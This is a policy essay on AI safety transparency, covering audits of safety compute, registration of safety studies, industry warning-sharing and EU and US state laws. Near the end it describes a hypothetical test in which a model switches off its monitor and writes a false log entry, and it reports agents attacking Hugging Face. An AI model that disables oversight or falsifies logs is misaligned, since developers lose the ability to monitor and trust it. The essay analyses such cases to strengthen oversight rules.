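An auditor could check such a figure if the company wrote down what counts as safety research, labelled each computing job when it started, and reported every three months. She could draw a random sample of the computing time labelled as safety. If she judged a quarter of it to be capability research, the 6% would fall to 4.5%. She would also have to sample the computing time for other research, because unlabelled safety work would raise the figure. Staff numbers are easier to audit, since payroll records list everyone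 once, but many researchers divide their time between safety and other work.

Companies can also give money to a fund that supports outside researchers. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now runs the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that were chosen from more than 100 proposals and had received over $5 million between them. Two concern systems of many interacting AI agents, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers from the three leading developers. So the fund has paid for at least some work that companies were neglecting.

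But the fund is small compared with the Alignment Project, which has £27 million according to UK AISI, the government institute that created it. The fund's independence from the companies has also weakened. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund until announcing in June 2025 that the institute would close. The companies' own association then took over. One grantee, Apollo Research, now also assesses OpenAI's models.

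### Keeping results from disappearing

Study registration means listing a study in a public record before anyone knows its result, so that others can notice if the result never appears. The United States opened a register for clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Support for registration grew after companies hid unwelcome results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had increased suicidal thoughts in children.

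Medical journals then did much to fill the register. In 2005, a group of leading journals began to refuse papers on unregistered trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714, according to a count by Zarin, Tse and Ide in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will report its results. A 2007 US law therefore required sponsors of many trials to post their results within 12 months of collecting the final data on the main outcome. Regulators could not enforce the law until a 2016 rule allowed fines, as *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains.

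In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under this law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late results were included. Companies did better than universities. Regulators could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but hadn't yet fined any.

Reporting was far worse where no law applied. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results on the American register in October 2020. US law covered only four of those trials, and neither British nor European law required the universities to post results for the rest on that register. Some of the results had probably appeared in journals, so the 90% figure overstates how much the universities withheld.

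*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* also counted results reported in journal articles and conference abstracts. Of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, 58% had reported results within two years and 81% within five, leaving about 200 with no reported results. Researchers had registered only 64% of the trials in advance.

When nobody enforces a reporting deadline, many results evidently go unreported, but a register lets outsiders count them. In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), Ben Goldacre, a doctor who campaigns for open trials, called for regular audits, better data and individual accountability. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes public pages that show how well some university hospitals follow seven registration and reporting practices. A similar page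 could show how many safety studies each AI developer had registered, reported and left overdue.

An entry for an AI safety study could be short. This invented example uses the earlier question of whether a chatbot keeps teenagers talking by ending its replies with questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date registered | 1 March 2027, two weeks before the study starts |
| Question | Do users aged 13 to 17 talk for longer when replies end with a question? |
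| System | One named model version, with its instructions and filters frozen for the study |
| Method | 20,000 volunteers, with parents' consent, split at random between replies with and without closing questions for four weeks |
| Main outcome | Average minutes per day in the fourth week |
| Result that would cause concern | An increase of 10% or more |
| Funding and control | The developer pays, a university chose the question, and neither can stop publication |
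| Results due | 15 October 2027, whatever they are |
| Exceptions | None |

If the teenagers talk for 14% longer and the developer publishes a paper about how much they enjoyed the chatbot, anyone who looks up the entry can see that the developer has swapped the main outcome. If nothing appears by 15 October, a journalist can ask why.

Developers could not sensibly register every experiment. A researcher may try a dozen small experiments in an afternoon, and the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study made 1,601 attempts. Registration makes most sense for studies that a company will use to decide whether to release a model, or will cite in public as evidence of safety. Readers could then give little weight to any reassuring result that was not registered in advance. For exploratory work, the company could publish the number of attempts. An auditor could compare the dates of entries with the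 computing records to catch any that staff wrote after seeing the results.

When revealing the research question would itself be dangerous, the company could publish a hash of its plan, a short string of characters calculated from the full text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a detailed plan, and changing a single comma gives a different hash. When the company releases the plan, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. However, a company could publish hashes of two plans with opposite predictions and release only the plan whose prediction came true. The register would therefore have to show how many plans had been hashed, and an outside reviewer would have to see the unreleased ones.

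Twelve months is also too long a deadline for AI, because a developer may replace its model within a year, whereas doctors may prescribe a drug for decades. Six months would give staff time to write a short report while people still used the system. If results could help attackers, the company could delay publication through a procedure like Navaie's and record the reason and a review date in a public log.

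### Getting rivals to share warnings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and alerts the industry to hazards. The aviation regulator pays for the system but doesn't receive the names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so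 the system's effect is hard to measure.

Self-driving car companies share much less. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who worked with records of crashes and near misses. The interviewees thought safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge. The records also take a lot of work to prepare and can reveal how a company trains its software, so even teams within a company disputed sharing them. Regulators require some crash reports, but these often lack the detail other designers would need, and companies seldom share more than they must.

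Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, but the difference from aviation makes commercial sense. Airlines fly similar aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. A self-driving car company competes largely on its ability to avoid crashes. AI developers resemble airlines when a catastrophe would bring regulation on all of them, but they resemble car companies when customers are choosing the more reliable chatbot. They are therefore more likely to share warnings about weapons than a method for reducing false answers.

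Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies could share simulated versions of dangerous road situations without revealing the software that handles them. AI developers could share tests in the same way. For example, a company could give its rivals 500 conversations that led its model to encourage self-harm, while keeping its training method secret.

AI developers already have a channel for some warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them had signed a voluntary sharing agreement by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

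- flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. It also reported that they had used what they shared to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. Three months later, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements".

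Neither document gives the number of warnings, how quickly members acted on them, or an example of a flaw that somebody fixed. The Forum could publish these figures without helping an attacker. *Frontier Model Forum*, an advice article for AI customers, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese firms that copy their models by training on the models' answers. If that is correct, the best-publicised use of the channel protects members' businesses at least as much as it protects the public.

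The agreement's scope also leaves large gaps. A finding that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier probably wouldn't fit any of the three categories. External researchers don't receive the warnings, and neither do developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

Competition law is one reason to keep the scope of joint research narrow. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the devices in their cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could do the kind of harm alleged in that case by agreeing that none of them would add an expensive safeguard.

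Exchanging warnings about attacks carries much less legal risk. In 2014 American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. The Forum's agreement permits members to use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. An agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend under competition law, because it would restrict what customers could buy.

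The Forum also wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It argues that companies will share less if each warning to a rival could trigger a duty to notify a regulator. The aviation system supports part of this argument, since people report more freely when they don't fear punishment. But aviation also has compulsory accident investigations, and the Forum, as an industry group, has an obvious interest in keeping compulsory reporting narrow.

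Many experts favour this kind of sharing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. One of the highest-rated measures combined incident reports with sharing security information. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed it would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release.

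These ratings apply to stronger measures than the Forum's. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey assumed the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and competent regulators supervised it. Only six respondents (7.9%) were industry employees, so the survey is also weak evidence of what companies would find practical.

### Having someone check

A company that writes its own safety plan can also decide for itself that it has succeeded. Anthropic tried to make that harder in February 2026 by rewriting its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs its most capable models. The policy now provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and external review of those reports.

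Anthropic pays outsiders bug bounties for finding jailbreaks. One of its roadmap goals was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic keeps the original wording online, so readers can check that it didn't lower the target, but it ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

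Other goals were easier to meet. In April Anthropic marked one as achieved because it had launched a set of ambitious research projects. Launching a project doesn't show that it will produce anything. Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

Risk reports have drawn more useful scrutiny. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

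METR also criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate it fully. This omission proved important, given the speed-up that METR estimated in the autumn. ETV Bharat reports that METR found the public version of the company's next risk report, from August, understated the acceleration. Outside readers could not have discovered this, because METR's judgement depended on private data.

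In its August report, Anthropic made the embarrassing disclosure that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company also downgraded its February verdict. Regular reports make such corrections more likely because staff have to return to their earlier claims.

METR's reviews have differed in depth and in how much Anthropic cut. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. It heavily redacted METR's study of the acceleration, which drew on far more data. METR accepts no payment from the companies, but they give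 it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other work.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors, so they have less reason than managers to prefer a lenient reviewer. But thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they hadn't requested a review of the August report when it came out. If every report had to be reviewed, the trustees wouldn't need to request it.

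A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February and had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, automated AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. The old thresholds may have been badly designed, and listing the changes is good practice. But reviewers should judge models against both the old and the new thresholds, so that a company can't avoid crossing a threshold by redefining it shortly before a model reaches it.

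### Letting staff speak

Employees are often the first to know when a company has shelved a study or cut a safety team, but they may have a lot to lose by telling anyone. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the agreements.

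The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning risk-related criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 66% to 75% of experts agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce the risks, although this again assumed that the law required them.

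Most suppressed research is probably suppressed quietly. A manager may ask for one revision after another until the author moves on to something else. A right to publish would help. For example, a company could have 60 days to review a safety paper, after which the researcher could release it unless a committee had recorded a specific danger. If the committee blocked the paper, the public log would list the paper's title and the general reason.

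The researcher would need to retain this right after she leaves the company, because people often leave over such disputes. She would also need an outside body to hear complaints, because a company that wants to punish someone can usually cite another reason, such as poor performance or careless handling of secrets. Colleagues can't easily tell whether that reason is genuine, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI show how hard this can be to judge from outside.

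### What one company can do alone

A company can publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, register its studies, invite reviewers and let its staff speak, all without its rivals' help. But it may lose business if its rivals don't do the same. Suppose two developers each run ten safety tests on equally safe models, and each gets three bad results. One registers and reports all ten tests, while the other publishes only its seven good results. A customer who compared only the published results would choose the second developer, so a careful customer would ask how many tests it had run and treat a refusal to answer as a bad sign.

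Medical journals reduced this disadvantage by requiring registration from every sponsor at once. Large customers could do the same for AI. If a health service considered only registered studies when it bought a chatbot, developers would have a commercial reason to register their studies, even without agreeing to do so together.

A warning helps only if someone receives it, so every developer that stays outside the Forum leaves its own users less protected. Figures on computing power are also more useful when several companies report them the same way. Business Today reports that Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, while acknowledging that no standard method exists.

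A promise to pause development is the hardest kind for a company to keep alone. Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, even if rivals continued, but its February policy dropped that commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite defends the change on the grounds that other developers had made no similar commitments. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms of the company, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both the employee and Calvin have a point. A pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but a company that will stop only if others do gives the public little protection while those others continue.

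Joint assessments are easier to arrange than joint pauses because no company has to give up its lead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's risk assessment in early 2026. METR tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year and wants regular outside assessments throughout the industry, though each company can still refuse to take part.

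## What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 into law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws require developers to assess certain dangers and report some of what they learn, but none requires safety research beyond that. Only the European rules provide for outside researchers to use a developer's models, and only through a voluntary code.

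### Which companies and which risks

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Companies can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

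On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The American laws share most of their wording. New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026 to bring it closer to California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies long passages from both. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three very similar except for the audits that Illinois requires. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and impose most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500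 million. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These state laws cover only catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws would not cover a chatbot that gave hundreds of people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations.

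The European Code covers more. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider others, including risks to public mental health and economic security, but they decide for themselves whether those risks are systemic. A developer could consider its chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers, conclude that it was not systemic, and stop studying it.

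### Research only as testing

Under the Code, a developer must test for each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Some of this testing must be an open-ended search for behaviour nobody predicted. The developer must also collect evidence that isn't specific to one model, for example through literature reviews, forecasts or interviews with people affected by AI.

The work that the Code requires is meant to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to develop, sell or use. No measure in the Code requires research into how neural networks work, or into alignment methods that might be ready in five years. An introductory passage states that the Code should encourage developers to advance the state of the art in safety, but no measure requires them to do so. The closest provision is in a list of eleven ways to monitor a released model, which includes "supporting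 the scientific study" of the model with universities, civil society, regulators or independent researchers. Signatories have to take the list into account, but they can choose other items, such as collecting feedback from users.

The Code also requires companies to give the people who manage systemic risk staff, money and computing power appropriate to the risk, but it sets no minimum. A company that gave safety 2% of its computing power and one that gave it 20% could both claim to comply.

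California leaves even more to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it uses outside assessors. If the framework promises to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law, but a developer that describes its approach without promising the test may legally skip it. New York requires a description "in detail", which makes a vague framework harder to defend, and its new enforcement office can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

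Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks makes their public promises more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

### What officials see and what the public sees

Before it sells a model in the EU, a signatory must give a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an explanation of how staff ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Random sampling stops the developer from showing officials only its most favorable transcripts. The developer may not redact anything unless a national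 security law requires it.

The public receives much less. A signatory must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The signatory makes that judgement first, although the Commission could challenge it.

In California, New York and Illinois, the public summary is the main document. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. State officials don't automatically receive the full results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they get a summary of any assessment of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. This summary is exempt from public-records laws. If a developer's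 public summary gave a failed test one sentence, European officials could still read the transcripts, but California officials might have little more than that sentence.

Each of these duties concerns a particular model. A developer that discovers a better way to detect deception, or finds that a popular safety method doesn't work, can keep the discovery private unless it affects the risk assessment of a model the law covers. The laws also don't cover studies of unemployment or loneliness unless the developer treats them as evidence of systemic or catastrophic risk.

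Under the American laws, a company can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers could then count how often a company cited trade secrets and how often public safety. Unlike Navaie's proposed log of withheld research, the laws set no date for reviewing redactions and give outsiders no procedure for challenging them.

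The ban on misleading statements might have more effect. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that a model had passed a test for help with nerve agents but omitted that it had failed four other versions of the test, a state attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading. The law would not cover the same omission in a paper about flattery, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

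### Who gets to examine the models

The Code's clearest provisions for outsiders apply after a model's release. To help monitor the model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. The evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where it exists, each version's written reasoning. The signatory may not train its models on the evaluators' work without permission.

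The Code also includes much of the protection that Longpre and colleagues sought in their safe-harbour proposal. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not misuse personal data, deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. Signatories can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

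The company still chooses the evaluators, although it must publish its selection criteria. Evaluators it rejects get neither the access nor the protection. The tests must concern systemic risk, so a researcher studying bias in job applications would probably not qualify. A company can also skip this provision for a model it can show is as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

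Independent evaluators must also normally test the model before release. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes exemptions for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. To count as independent under the Code, an evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer can't control the evaluator's conclusions.

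Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit by an outside firm. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties to publish a framework, follow it and report honestly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", but the law's text is narrower than that description. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without deciding whether the tests were good or the model was safe.

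The auditor can see far more than the public, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the law. It must assess the company's internal controls and describe any important deviation from the rules. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the evidence in full.

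According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. It does provide for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the committee described as supporting AI research and safety testing. The cluster would not give anyone access to a closed model, and the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

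On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, so an auditor who meets resistance would have to rely on publicity or on the White House.

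### A test that harmed nobody

A hypothetical case shows how much a developer could keep to itself. In March 2028, the developer's staff test an unreleased model that the company's engineers already use. They give the model a programming task and a way to switch off the software that monitors it, to see whether it will. In 6 of 200 runs, the model switches off the monitor and then writes a false entry in the log. The test takes place on isolated computers, and nobody is hurt.

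The three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" promptly, but the company does not have to report this case to any of the states. Most kinds of incident on the laws' list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That kind counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the staff designed this test to elicit it.

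Under the European Code, the test result is at most a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A company may have to revise its risk assessment after one, and the AI Office would learn the result from the company's report on the model.

| Rules | Urgent report | Later report to officials | What the public could read |
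|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | None | Full results, normally by the day the model goes on sale | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| California | None | A confidential summary, usually quarterly, if the test was part of an assessment of internal use | A summary of risk assessments when the company releases the model |
| New York | None | As in California, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
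| Illinois | None | As in California, to the state's emergency management agency | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |

If the developer abandoned the model before release, none of these rules would oblige it to publish the result. If the model were already on sale in Europe, the developer might have to update its report to the AI Office. It would have a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to submit it.

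Suppose the model did the same thing during an engineer's ordinary work, and staff realised on Monday 6 March that it had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests would not apply. New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours, by Thursday 9 March. California would allow 15 days, until 21 March. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in any of the three states. In Europe the event would still be a near miss, unless the model had done something like copying itself out of the company's systems or attacking someone else's, in which case the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office.

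The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was probably serious enough to fall under the European five-day rule. It is less clear whether the attack meets the state definition, because it injured nobody and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' hacking test was "designed to elicit" tampering with logs.

California and Illinois also protect employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. The testers in the example would qualify, but an economist at the same company probably would not. The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

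### Whether to make companies look

The exception for tests means officials learn some things later, but if every alarming result started a 72-hour clock, staff would have a reason to design gentler tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who study law and economics, models this problem. When companies don't have to pay for the harm their products cause, they investigate dangers more if they can keep bad findings private. Under compulsory disclosure, customers learn more of what a company knows, but the company may investigate less. In their model, this conflict disappears if companies must pay for all the harm they cause.

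Requiring developers to disclose faults could discourage them from testing. In a hypothetical case, a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault, and catching the fault early saves the developer $12 million. If the developer can keep the result private, the test is worth 0.2 × 12 − 1 = $1.4 million to it. If it has to publish the fault and loses $10 million through delays and lost sales, the test is worth 0.2 × (12 − 10) − 1 = −$0.6 million, so it would be better off not running the test.

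Confidential reporting could solve the company's problem. If telling officials cost it $3 million instead of $10 million, the test would again be worth running, with an expected gain of 0.2 × (12 − 3) − 1 = $0.8 million. This is a good argument for the confidential reports in the European and American rules. But customers and other developers would learn of the fault only if officials passed on a warning.

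Another answer is to require the test. Without such a duty, developers that search less will have less to report, so a company with two people searching for deception will seem safer on paper than one with fifty. The penalty for breaching the duty must also be large enough. In the example, a company facing California's maximum fine of $1 million would run the test only if it thought the chance of being fined for skipping it was above 60%. With a $3 million fine, the chance would have to be above 20%. A fine of several hundred million euros would deter the company from skipping the test even if it thought the chance of being fined was only 1%.

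Critics of compulsory research worry that companies will do it badly. If the law listed ten tests, a developer could run the same ten every year, long after its models had learned to recognise them, and its best researchers would spend their time on paperwork. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art methods and open-ended testing. But officials will find it hard to judge what is state of the art when the companies they supervise do much of the leading work. Smaller companies may also struggle to pay for tests designed for the largest, which is one reason to have a revenue threshold.

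An AI regulator could compel research without a fixed list of required studies, as drug regulators do. The same 2007 law that made sponsors of many clinical trials post their results lets American regulators order a company to run a particular safety study on a drug already on sale, and set a timetable for it. An AI regulator with that power could order a developer to find out whether ending every reply with a question keeps teenagers talking. The regulator would choose the question, so a developer could not avoid the subject by never collecting the data. The order would have to arrive before the company replaced the model, and the regulator would need staff who could recognize a study designed to produce the result the company wanted.
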